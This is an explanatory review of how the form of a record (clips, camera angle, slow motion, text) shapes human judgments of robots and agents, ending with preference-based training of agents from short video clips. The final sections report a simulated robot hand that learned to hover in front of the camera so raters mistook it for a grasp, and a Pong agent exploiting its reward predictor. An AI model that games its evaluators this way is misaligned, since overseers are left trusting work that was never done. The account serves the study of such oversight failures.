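# How the presentation of agent behavior shapes human judgments of it

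## Judging an agent from a record of its behavior

An agent is a robot or program that takes a sequence of actions toward a goal. The people who buy, supervise or train agents can rarely watch everything an agent does, so they judge it from a record, such as a video, a few chosen clips, a log or a written report. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human-computer interaction have studied how the form of the record affects the judgment. Two people can judge the same behavior differently because they saw it filmed from different angles, cut at different points or described in different words.

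A city official might have to decide whether a company's delivery robots may use the sidewalks with nobody watching them, based on five short clips and one figure from the company. This is close to a real situation. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that more than 20 robots delivering groceries around a store in Seoul cover 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three, because the monitoring system gives operators a task only when a robot needs help.

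Even the single figure can be misread. Lee's article gives it as a share of journeys in the headline and as a share of distance in the text, and the two can differ widely. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometers a month on their own, so the remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 kilometers. If each journey is 2 kilometers long and each intervention lasts for 50 meters (both guesses), there are roughly 3,500 journeys and 1,100 interventions a month. If no journey needs more than one intervention, a person helps with nearly a third of them.

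The robot's policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it picks an action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one stretch of behavior, such as a whole trip or ten seconds of it. The official is a rater, a person who judges behavior in order to choose, supervise or train an agent. Presentation is the form in which the behavior reaches the rater: medium, viewpoint, selection, length, added explanation and wording. Fidelity is how closely a judgment formed from a presentation matches the facts, or the judgment the same person would form with full access. Those two standards can differ, since an official who followed a robot around for a month might still misjudge it.

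### From behavior to decision

Recording, selection, display, interpretation and decision come between the robot's trip and the official's signature. The later steps can't restore what the recording misses. On March 22, 2026, a robot from the delivery company Serve Robotics crashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. According to the company's account in the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*, all three of the robot's sensor systems failed to detect the wall. A log of detected obstacles would have shown a clear path up to the impact, and a camera across the street would have shown the crash but not why the robot kept going.

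People then choose which recordings to share. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that videos of this crash, and of another robot's collision with a shelter two days later, went viral. Footage of a robot passing a bus shelter without incident doesn't attract that audience. Sellers have the opposite incentive, which is to show successes. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), a paper on agent summaries (small sets of clips chosen to convey how an agent behaves in general), notes that sports scouting videos often show only an athlete's successes.

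Display covers playback speed, cropping, captions and anything else on the screen. Amir and Amir asked people to compare players of a Pac-Man game and left the score off the screen so that participants would judge the play itself. The right medium also depends on the agent. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, suggest video for a home robot and text or charts for an investment adviser. They also note that it is difficult to give viewers enough context without giving them too much detail.

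People who watch the same footage can interpret it differently. In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed a Serve robot that kept swerving into the path of his mobility scooter in West Hollywood until the two collided. The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025) reports more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Under a television station's post of the incident, a comment siding with the robot got over 2,900 likes, and another accused Chaney of colliding on purpose. On Chaney's own account, most commenters were sympathetic, and many blamed the company. Popular comments are a poor sample of viewers, but these show clear disagreement.

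Chaney thought that the robot's movement "seemed really intentional." The company traced it to a system that is meant to predict where pedestrians are heading and yield to them, but that had instead put the robot in the way. Nobody could have learned this cause from the video. The two sides even disagree about how the encounter ended. The company says the robot came to a full stop, while Chaney says in KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) that it stopped and then backed into the scooter.

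Viewers also have to extend what they saw to situations they did not see. Amir and colleagues point out that researchers do not know how people do this. One viewer may infer the robot's goal and reason from that, while another may match each new situation to the most similar clip. After watching the same five clips, the two would then expect the robot to behave differently at a flooded crosswalk.

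The decision also depends on factors such as the harm each kind of mistake could do and the available options. An official who thinks the robots are good may still want an operator on call. That safeguard has a gap if the operator acts only when the system requests help, because a glass wall that a robot cannot detect would not trigger a request.

### Action values and choices between clips

Many of the agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning. The designer defines a reward, a number for how good each step is, and training adjusts the agent's policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. An action's Q-value is the total future reward expected if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterward, usually with later rewards counting for less. On an empty sidewalk, drifting left and drifting right have nearly the same Q-value, but at a curb with a van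 turning in, waiting has a high Q-value and rolling forward a very low one. A wide gap between the best and worst actions means that a mistake could greatly reduce the expected reward, and researchers use such gaps to find moments worth showing. However, Q-values are the agent's own estimates, so a robot that cannot detect glass may assign a good value to driving through it.

Reward also enters the standard account of how raters choose. Let R(A) and R(B) be the total reward of two trajectories. The usual preference model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a rater picks A as a logistic function of the difference:

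P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this form for whole trajectories. The number β sets how strictly choices follow reward; at zero, the rater chooses at random. With β at 1, the rater chooses trajectory A 50% of the time when the two rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training agents from such choices, stresses that only the difference matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as rewards of 1 and 0. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win. That paper also allows for a constant rate of rater error, since people sometimes press the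 wrong button even when the answer is obvious.

The formula has no term for presentation. It assumes the rater responds to R(A) and R(B), but a rater can only respond to what appears on the screen. Suppose clip A is worth 5 points and clip B is worth 4, after a 2-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian's bag. With β at 1, a rater who sees everything picks A 73% of the time. If the camera angle hides the collision, B appears to be worth 6, and the rater picks A only 27% of the time.

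A second mismatch between the model and human judgment would remain even with perfect footage. *RoDiF* (2026) describes a task that gives reward only at the goal. Two clips that both stop short have equal total rewards, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either one. But people plainly would not choose at random if one robot moved toward the goal and the other moved away from it. The paper's remedy is to score each action by its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the situation the agent was already in, so that the robot that made progress scores higher.

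### What studies measure

Whether a presentation "works" depends on what a study asks people to do afterward. Six outcomes cover most of the research.

| Outcome | What the person does | What a researcher can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores trust, helpfulness or understanding, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | Nothing directly; it is an opinion |
| Choice between agents | Picks which agent to use | The agents' actual performance |
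| Prediction | Names the agent's next action in a given situation | What the policy does there |
| Taking control | Decides whether to override the agent at a given moment | Whether the policy would have gone wrong |
| Errors found | Looks for faults in the agent's behavior | The faults that are really there |
| Confidence | Reports how sure they are of an answer | How often such answers are right |

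Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers too often collect only ratings, which measure what people think of an explanation but not whether it helped them do anything. Some newer studies collect both kinds of evidence. *From Actions to Words* (2025) had participants evaluate summaries and then, in a separate task, match a summary to the right agent. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked people to find an agent's faults using either a tool for querying its behavior or a fixed highlight video.

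These outcomes often vary independently, most obviously because they require different information. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who read a sentence stating the agent's next action were right 28.7% of the time, though the same sentence would have given them a perfect score on a test of the next action. Accuracy on the goal was 53.0% with a video of the agent in a similar moment from its training, 34.9% with a forecast of the agent's rewards, and 22.5% with an image marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. Accuracy did not correlate with how easy people found the task or how well they felt they understood each explanation. When people had the next-action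 sentence, they were right less often the more confident they were.

For one pair of agents, Amir and Amir found that participants chose the better player more often from clips picked for importance than from random clips, but felt no more confident in their choices. They guess that this is because people base their confidence on what they saw and cannot take into account what a summary left out.

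Judgments also depend on how closely people attend to an explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants were better at catching its errors when it showed similar meals as examples, but they trusted and preferred it more when it listed the ingredients it had recognized. In a companion experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer, and they trusted and preferred it more when it showed examples. A prediction task forces people to study an explanation that they might skim when making a decision. The advice concerned single photographs, so the results apply to robots and other agents only by analogy, but they are a good reason to distrust a study that draws conclusions about an outcome it didn't measure.

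### Five clips and a 2% failure rate

Suppose the robot fails in 2% of its trips, and the official gets five clips, each from a different trip picked at random. The chance that all five trips went well is 0.98 to the fifth power, so about 90.4% of officials in this position would see no failures. The other 9.6% would see at least one failure in five clips, a rate of 20% or more, which is at least ten times the true rate. Random selection gives the true rate on average, but no single set of five clips can show a rate close to 2%.

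The 9.6% figure is correct only if every clip from a failed trip shows the failure. If each clip instead covers a random tenth of its trip and the failure lasts only a moment, the figure drops to about 1%. The official would have to watch 149 complete trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Comparing robots is also hard. If a rival fails in 10% of trips, its five clips will still all be clean 59% of the time, and in slightly more than half of comparisons the official would see ten clean clips and so no difference between the robots.

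If a company shows only clips of its robot succeeding, the clips will look the same whether the robot fails on 2% of trips or 40%. They show that the robot can do the job, but not how often it does.

Clips picked for risk, such as the curb with the turning van, show how the robot behaves when a mistake would be serious. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tested such clips using two simulated driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. People who had seen moments picked for risk were more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. People who had seen random moments, or one continuous minute of driving, made no such distinction.

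Clips of risky moments, however, are a poor guide to how often the robot fails. At 3,500 trips a month, a 2% failure rate produces 70 failures, more than enough to fill all five clips and convince the official that the robot is hopeless. Amir and Amir therefore want summaries to convey how likely the situations in them are, and putting "2 trips in 100" beside the clips would help the official a lot. That figure would not help with a danger the robot fails to recognize. If software uses the robot's own Q-values to pick the risky moments, the approach to the glass bus shelter may look no riskier than empty sidewalk, and the official will never see it.

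## Robots seen in person, on video and in virtual reality, from 2005 on

Robotics researchers started comparing live robots with filmed ones because live trials are slow and expensive. A University of Hertfordshire group studying household robots had spent about two months on its largest trial, which had only 28 participants. Researchers could show a film to far more people, who would all see exactly the same robot behavior. They could also film a rough version of a scenario, see how people reacted and reshoot scenes before running a full trial.

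All of this depends on people judging a filmed robot roughly as they would judge a real one, and in the mid-2000s there was little evidence that they do. Kidd's 2003 MIT thesis, *Sociable robots*, had compared a robot in the room with one on television. In 2006 Woods, Walters and colleagues cited the thesis as finding no significant difference in how people rated a robot head's personality, and made their own comparison in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*.

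### The Hertfordshire trials

Woods and colleagues had a wheeled robot bring a television remote to each of fifteen people sitting in an armchair, approaching from the front, the left or the right. The participants also watched a film of the same scene with an actor in the chair. The film cut between a view of the room and the view from the chair. Half the trials began with the film and half with the robot. The approach from the front was the least popular, both live and on film. The researchers had expected people to prefer it because the robot would be in full view the whole time. They could have discovered their mistake from the film alone, which supports the use of video.

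The film reproduced the group's preferences better than individual ones. Among the 14 people who named a favorite direction both times, the totals were identical in the two media (7 for the right, 6 for the left and 1 for the front), but 8 people (57%) named the same direction twice. With those totals, about 44% would match by chance. Woods and colleagues plausibly attribute the changes to people having no strong preference between left and right.

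Thirteen of the 15 people (87%) gave the same verdict on the robot's speed (too slow, about right or too fast) live and on film, compared with about 47% expected by chance. Agreement on whether the robot stopped too close or too far away was between 60% and 80%, depending on the direction. Ratings of comfort and practicality did not differ significantly between live and film. However, with 15 people, a test like this reliably detects only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a fairly large one.

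*Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, by Walters, Lohse and colleagues, summarizes a follow-up with 42 people and more situations: sitting in the open, sitting at a table, standing in the open and standing against a wall. The live and filmed results again agreed closely. People who were seated or had their back to a wall disliked a robot coming straight at them and preferred it to come from the front left or front right. One difference was that people sitting at the table rated all directions as about equally efficient with the real robot, but on film they rated approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind.

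Woods and colleagues wanted to use video for pilot studies and did not think it could replace live trials. Of the first 15 participants, many of whom had a background in computing or robotics, 93% preferred the live version, although 80% thought the film represented it well. The researchers also expected video to work less well the more a robot and a person have to respond to each other. They compared this to experiments in which babies happily interacted with their mothers over live video but became distressed when they saw a recording, because the mother on the screen no longer reacted to them. The Hertfordshire task suited film because a robot that drives up to a chair and stops barely has to respond to the person.

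Walters and colleagues went on to show films of a home robot to 233 people in Germany, Britain and Sweden, to find out whether viewers could tell a talkative version of the robot from a reserved one. In a pre-test with 54 students, the film ended with the robot driving back to the living room by itself. This scene impressed the students so much that it hid the differences between the two versions, so the researchers moved the main questionnaire to before it. The timing of the ratings affected the result, even though every scene in the film was accurate.

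### Presence, taking part and visual information

Replacing a live robot with a film changes at least three things. The robot is no longer in the room, the viewer no longer takes part, and the picture is flat and cropped. The Hertfordshire trials changed all of these together, so they could not have shown which one caused a difference in answers. The answers mostly agreed, but two effects may have canceled each other out. Later experiments varied fewer things at a time.

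In a study by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), all participants moved books together with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. The robot could react to them in both conditions, and they readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both. According to the summary by Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, people were more likely to fulfill an unusual request from the robot when it was physically present, and they gave it more personal space. The difference in fulfilling the request is more informative, since the difference in personal space is hard to interpret when nobody has to leave room for a screen to move.

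The difference between the present robot and the filmed one may have come from the video's lack of depth. Some participants had a second screen showing the scene from above, which Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, describe as a way to make up for the missing depth. The difference remained, so physical presence is the more likely cause, although a second screen is a crude substitute for seeing in three dimensions.

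Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and came to a similar view. Robots were more persuasive, made a better impression and led to better performance in the room than on a screen. When both were on a screen, people responded no differently to a robot than to an animated character. Li infers that people respond to the robot's presence in the room rather than to its having a physical body. Because the survey tallied the directions of effects, it does not show how big the advantage is. It also provides little evidence about recordings, since Mara and colleagues count only four experiments in it that compared humanoid robots in the room with video of them.

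Mara and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of visual information. At a museum in Austria, 120 people watched an actor talk for about four and a half minutes with Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot, about appointments, web searches and a birthday present. A hidden technician operated the robot so that every performance followed the same script, and none of the participants interacted with it. One group watched live. The others saw a recording made from the same position, either as 2D video, as 3D video through special glasses, or through a virtual reality headset.

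The researchers analyzed answers from 119 people. "Immediacy" is the feeling of being right there with the robot. Both ratings below run from 1 to 7.

| How people saw the robot | Immediacy | Human likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 4.88 | 3.53 |
| Virtual reality | 4.48 | 2.91 |
| 3D video | 3.86 | 3.30 |
| 2D video | 3.43 | 3.11 |

Viewing method explained about 16% of the variation in immediacy. Live viewers felt significantly closer to the scene than either video group, but not significantly closer than the headset group. This is mostly a sign that the setup worked, since the questions covered things like whether Roboy seemed to be within reach. Viewing method explained less of the variation in human likeness (about 7%), and the only significant difference was between live viewing and virtual reality. This is odd, because the headset group was closest to the live group in immediacy but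 furthest from it in human likeness. The overall test for human likeness only just reached significance, and the study had five outcomes, so the result might well be a fluke.

Mara and colleagues found no significant differences in how eerie the robot seemed, how much people liked it or whether they would buy one. They had chosen their sample size to detect effects that explain at least about 9% of the variation. The estimates were 5% for eeriness and 2% each for liking and buying, so the experiment rules out large effects but could have missed small ones. They suggest that virtual reality could replace a live robot in studies like theirs, where people only watch a conversation.

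Tsoi and colleagues tested how taking part in an interaction affects people's judgments of a robot, using four groups of 40 people each. The first group followed a wheeled robot around obstacles in a laboratory, then worked with it on a mock art-forgery investigation, in which the robot led them to pictures and asked them to count objects. The second group did the same tasks in a simulated copy of the laboratory, steering an avatar with a keyboard. The third group watched recordings of the laboratory sessions, and the fourth watched recordings of the simulated ones. Each viewer saw one particular participant's session, so differences in what the robot did can't explain why viewers and participants disagreed.

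In the art task, people who took part rated the robot as more competent than people who watched did. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 7. The two marked with an asterisk are calculated from the overall averages that Tsoi and colleagues report.

| | Took part | Watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Real laboratory | 5.59 | 5.29* |
| Simulation | 5.53* | 5.11 |

Ratings here were almost the same whether people sat at a keyboard or stood next to the robot, but they were 0.3 to 0.4 points lower when people watched instead of taking part. Tsoi and colleagues report that taking part had an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, but the averages and standard errors in the paper imply about twice that, which is still modest.

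The result was reversed when people only had to follow the robot. In the real laboratory, people who watched a recording rated the robot's competence at 5.05, while people who had followed it themselves rated it at 4.65. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which also used only a following task, found a difference in the same direction in simulation. Watching can therefore make a robot look better or worse depending on the task, so researchers can't correct for this by adjusting video ratings by a fixed amount.

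In both tasks, people rated the simulated robot about 0.4 standard deviations better than the real one at reading people's feelings and thoughts. Tsoi and colleagues suspect that this is because the avatars behaved much more simply than real people, so there was less for the robot to misread. People also reported more mental demand, effort and frustration in the simulation. Discomfort with the robot did not differ significantly between real and simulated settings, or between taking part and watching.

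The people in the real laboratory answered flyers or heard about the study by word of mouth, while the other three groups came from an online recruitment service and took part from home. Differences between the laboratory group and the others may therefore partly reflect who took part. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the study with everyone in person.

### When taking part exposes a fault

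In *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, Canning, Donahue and Scheutz ran three experiments in which people saw only the view from a robot's camera. In the first, 24 people directed two robots at once to search for a place with a strong radio signal. One robot was real and the other was simulated in a copy of the same room, but nobody told the participants this. Although the two performed equally well, participants rated the real one higher for collaboration (4.76 against 3.53 on a nine-point scale) and usefulness (4.51 against 3.38).

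In the second experiment, 137 people each watched a recording from only one of the robots, in which someone else gave it commands, and the difference disappeared. Canning and colleagues thought this might be because people could no longer compare the two robots or no longer had a task of their own. So in the third experiment, 183 people watched a recording and then gave the robot commands themselves. They believed they were directing it, but they were watching another recording, and their driving commands had no effect.

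The robot's rating for usefulness fell from 6.84 while people watched to 4.50 after they had tried to steer it. Most of this drop probably came from using a robot that didn't obey, rather than from taking part. The footage they had watched beforehand showed the robot obeying somebody else, so, like a buyer watching a demonstration, they couldn't tell whether it would obey them.

In the third experiment, people rated real and simulated footage differently only if they believed they were in control and had first seen a short film of the robot's body. The direction of the difference depended on which robot they had seen. With so many combinations of robot and footage, I would not rely on any one of them, but they suggest that prior knowledge of a robot changes how people interpret its camera feed.

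### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different responses. People's comfort is fairly similar with live and filmed robots. It did not differ significantly in the Hertfordshire pilot, and Tsoi and colleagues found no significant effect on discomfort. Ratings of competence differ modestly, and which format rates higher depends on the task. The clearest advantage of a robot's physical presence is in how people behave. People comply more with odd requests from a robot in the room, and in a 2022 experiment that Tsoi and colleagues cite, they made fewer mistakes in exercises when a robot coach was physically present than when it appeared on a live video stream.

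Canning and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated a robot about equally trustworthy and competent whether it was in the room or shown life-size on video. In the book-moving experiment, the robot's presence made people more willing to do as it asked. Both results can hold, because a person can rate two robots equally trustworthy and still find it harder to refuse the one in front of them.

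People in the book-moving experiment also gave more positive questionnaire answers about the present robot, and Li's survey is consistent with this, whereas Mara and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people liked Roboy. Presence may matter more when people work with a robot than when they watch someone else talk to it, or Mara and colleagues' 119 participants may have been too few to reveal a small effect. They also mention a larger review of 65 experiments, of which only six compared a live robot with video of the same robot. The results were inconclusive, and the video version did better in two experiments.

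A film of a robot passing a bench therefore gives the city official deciding about delivery robots decent evidence of whether people on the bench would mind how it approached. The official would do better to go and watch on the sidewalk to learn whether pedestrians would step aside for the robot or do what it asked, because film is poor evidence of that.

### Playback speed and camera position

The comparisons so far don't consider how the video was filmed or played back, which can make the same event look quite different. The best evidence comes from footage of people. In four experiments reported in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016), 1,610 people watched surveillance footage of a murder or broadcast replays of violent contact in professional football. Viewers who saw an action in slow motion were more likely to think it was intentional.

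Part of the reason is that slow motion makes it seem as if the person had more time to think. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that viewers of one crime-scene video rated how much time the shooter had to assess the situation, from 0 (almost no time) to 100 (quite a lot), at 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion. In a simulation based on people's answers, 39 out of 1,000 juries were unanimous that the shooter intended to kill at regular speed, compared with 150 in slow motion. The jury figures make the effect on individuals look bigger than it was. If the juries had 12 members who voted independently, the share of viewers who saw intent to kill would have risen from about 76% to 85%.

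*Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, in Chicago Booth Review, reports that slow-motion viewers judged the act as more intentional even when they knew how much time had really passed. Bownds (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, describes four further experiments with 2,737 people, in which showing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

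Slow motion seems to affect the judgments of trained people too. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees tended to choose more severe penalties after watching fouls in slow motion, most clearly for high-impact tackles. This may be because viewers get used to the slower speed. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* cites experiments in which slow motion began to look fairly normal after people had watched it for a while, and real-time action then looked up to 30% faster.

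Camera position has a similar influence. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, compared footage from police body cameras and dashboard cameras. In one experiment, 250 people watched real police incidents, and those who saw body camera footage rated the officers' actions as less intentional (5.10 against 5.61 out of 7). They also assigned less blame and recommended less punishment. Staged videos, in which both cameras recorded one actor bumping into another, gave the same result, so the difference is not solely because the two cameras tend to capture different kinds of incidents. Across all eight experiments, the correlation between camera type and perceived intent was 0.30.

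Turner and colleagues' results suggest that viewers of body camera footage attribute less intent to the wearer because the wearer is mostly out of the picture. In a test with everyday actions such as tipping over a cup, the average rating of intent was 4.97 when the body camera showed nothing of the wearer, 6.46 when it showed the wearer's arms or feet, and 6.40 for the dashboard view. Adding the wearer's name and photograph to the footage did not have this effect, so viewers apparently have to see the body move. The researchers also tested whether viewers make excuses for an officer because they see things through the officer's eyes, but asking some viewers to take the officer's perspective made no difference.

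All of these clips showed people. None of the robot experiments above varied playback speed or compared judgments of one scene filmed from two positions, so they don't show whether either effect applies to robots. If both do, a robot's onboard camera would work like a body camera, and a company that released only onboard footage of a collision would make the robot look less deliberate than a bystander's phone video would. Slow motion might also make viewers think the robot had more time to brake than it did. The slow-motion effect seems more likely to transfer, because it depends on how long an event seems to last and doesn't require viewers to believe that a robot has intentions.

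Walters and colleagues set out the Hertfordshire group's filming guidelines, which call for a wide opening shot, action in real time where possible, and a fade wherever the film skips ahead. The guidelines also forbid shots from the robot's point of view, so that viewers empathize with the human and not with the robot. That rule is reasonable for a study of how people feel about a robot in their home, but it favors the human's perspective.

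### Written accounts compared with video

In their last experiment, Turner and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by describing the event in words to 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois. Everyone read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a stopped car and startled the driver, who then accelerated and crashed. Some also watched 70 seconds of footage from a body camera or a dashboard camera.

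| What people saw | Perceived intent (1 to 7) | Would indict the officer for assault |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73.4% |
| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 48.6% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.63 | 70.6% |

Adding body camera footage to the written report made the officer's actions seem more intentional but made people less willing to indict. The researchers had not predicted that people who read only the report would rate intent low, or that ratings of intent would not match decisions to indict. They suggest that these readers imagined the scene differently from what the cameras showed. The experiment concerned a police officer, so it is only indirect evidence about written descriptions of robots, but it is a reason not to assume that text is a neutral substitute for video.

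## Training agents on people's choices between video clips, 2017

In the experiments with filmed robots, viewers' opinions, mistaken or not, had no effect on what the robot did later. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, used such judgments to train agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compared short clips of an agent's behavior, and the agent learned to do more of what they picked, so misreading a clip could change how the agent behaved.

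Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and comparisons for years. Some had asked people to compare whole trajectories, which takes longer than comparing clips, and others had asked them to watch the agent while it learned. Neither method was practical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior and trained a model to predict their preferences for the rest. The method was meant for tasks like scrambling an egg, where people easily recognize good work but struggle to write a reward function for it.

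### The training loop

The agent starts by acting at random. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a rater, who clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" pairs and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip.

A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to predict the rater's choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two totals into a probability that the rater picks clip A. Training adjusts the network to make the rater's actual choices as probable as possible. When the rater picked A, the quantity to minimize is:

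loss = −log P(A over B)

If the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.1 when the predictor gave A a 90% chance and 2.3 when it gave A a 10% chance, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps every prediction at 95%.

The agent's policy then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the predicted reward instead of one written by a designer. While the policy is learning, the agent's changing behavior supplies new clips, and the rater's answers about them are used to update the predictor. The program trains three predictors and shows the rater the pairs on which their predictions differ most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

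The loop needs a steady supply of new clips. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. In DeepMind's post about the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that the predictor has to estimate the reward in situations that nobody has rated. If the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out.

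### What raters saw and how well the agents learned

The researchers tested the loop on simulated robots and on Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the method.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Example of what to prefer | The robot that moves to the right faster | The player that shoots enemy ships and doesn't get shot |

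Raters typically took three to five seconds per pair of clips. They were instructed to choose the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Before rating an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because short clips alone often don't reveal what a game is about. They also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, such as how many lives it had left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they had to treat its play as average.

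On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the real reward. To see how much human error mattered, the researchers also trained agents on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher real reward. On the robot tasks, the program usually needed 50% to 100% as many comparisons as people did. On most Atari games, agents trained on people's choices did about as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. The results for people and the program can be compared only roughly, because the researchers trained just one agent per task on human choices, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the robot tasks.

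In the driving game Enduro, agents learned better from people's choices than from the simulated rater's. An agent exploring at random rarely manages to pass another car, so it has little real reward to learn from. People rewarded any progress toward passing a car, so the agent could learn from partial progress.

The method also worked for goals that had no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers rated the backflip clips themselves and judged the result by eye, so the experiment shows that the method can teach a new behavior but not how reliably contractors could teach one.

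The robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning the backflip. The rater saw 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, a total of 45 minutes, or about 1% of that experience.

### What a clip of one or two seconds leaves out

The researchers chose the clip length mainly to save the raters' time. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Past a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips gave the predictor more information per comparison but less per frame. In the Atari games, they were also often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

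Such short clips can work because the rater doesn't have to judge a whole strategy. The predictor learns how good individual moments are, and reinforcement learning then finds behavior that leads to many good moments. This fails when the value of a moment depends on something outside the clip. A delivery robot that cuts across a driveway looks efficient in a 1.7-second clip, and a rater who follows the instructions has to ignore the van that might arrive two seconds later.

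The clearest failure was in Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks. The agent never learned to beat the first level from human choices, and the researchers suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. That is plausible, since the agent could learn the game from accurate answers: with a simulated rater, it eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors may instead have been inconsistent with each other. The researchers didn't test whether people would have chosen differently after watching more of the game.

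A choice between two clips also conveys very little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimated that a rater provides only a few hundred bits an hour. They kept the 1.7-second clips and the instruction to judge only what is visible, but first trained the agent on recordings of human play. This often halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, one of Christiano's coauthors, suggested letting raters use language or point to the parts of the screen that show good behavior.

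### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's post also describes a failure that does not appear in the paper. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts on video. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. Raters approved of these apparent grasps, and training reinforced them. The video's lack of depth mattered here, unlike in the book-moving experiment, because it hid whether the agent had done the task at all.

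Agents can learn policies that "trick the evaluators," as OpenAI puts it, without intending to trick anyone. A hand that moves at random will sometimes end up in front of the object. Raters prefer those clips to clips with the hand off to the side, so the predictor learns to give that position a high reward, and the policy moves the hand there more often. The same process would have produced a real grasp if raters had been able to tell one from a hand in front of the object.

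Raters can even prefer hovering to real attempts at grasping. Suppose a half-trained agent grasps the object in 30% of its attempts, while hovering looks like a grasp every time. If raters always prefer an apparent grasp to a visible failure, they choose hovering in the 70% of comparisons where the real attempt fails. They also choose it in half of the rest, where the two look the same, for a total of 85%. This happens even if the raters are careful and follow their instructions. A predictor that received the exact positions of the hand and the object would still learn to reward hovering, because it is trained to match the raters' choices.

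More feedback helped in Pong, where the agent was exploiting the predictor's bad guesses about situations nobody had rated. A rater who saw the endless rallies could correct those guesses. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the grasping failure to the human feedback itself. More comparisons or more raters would have repeated that error, because every rater would have seen the same misleading view from the same camera.

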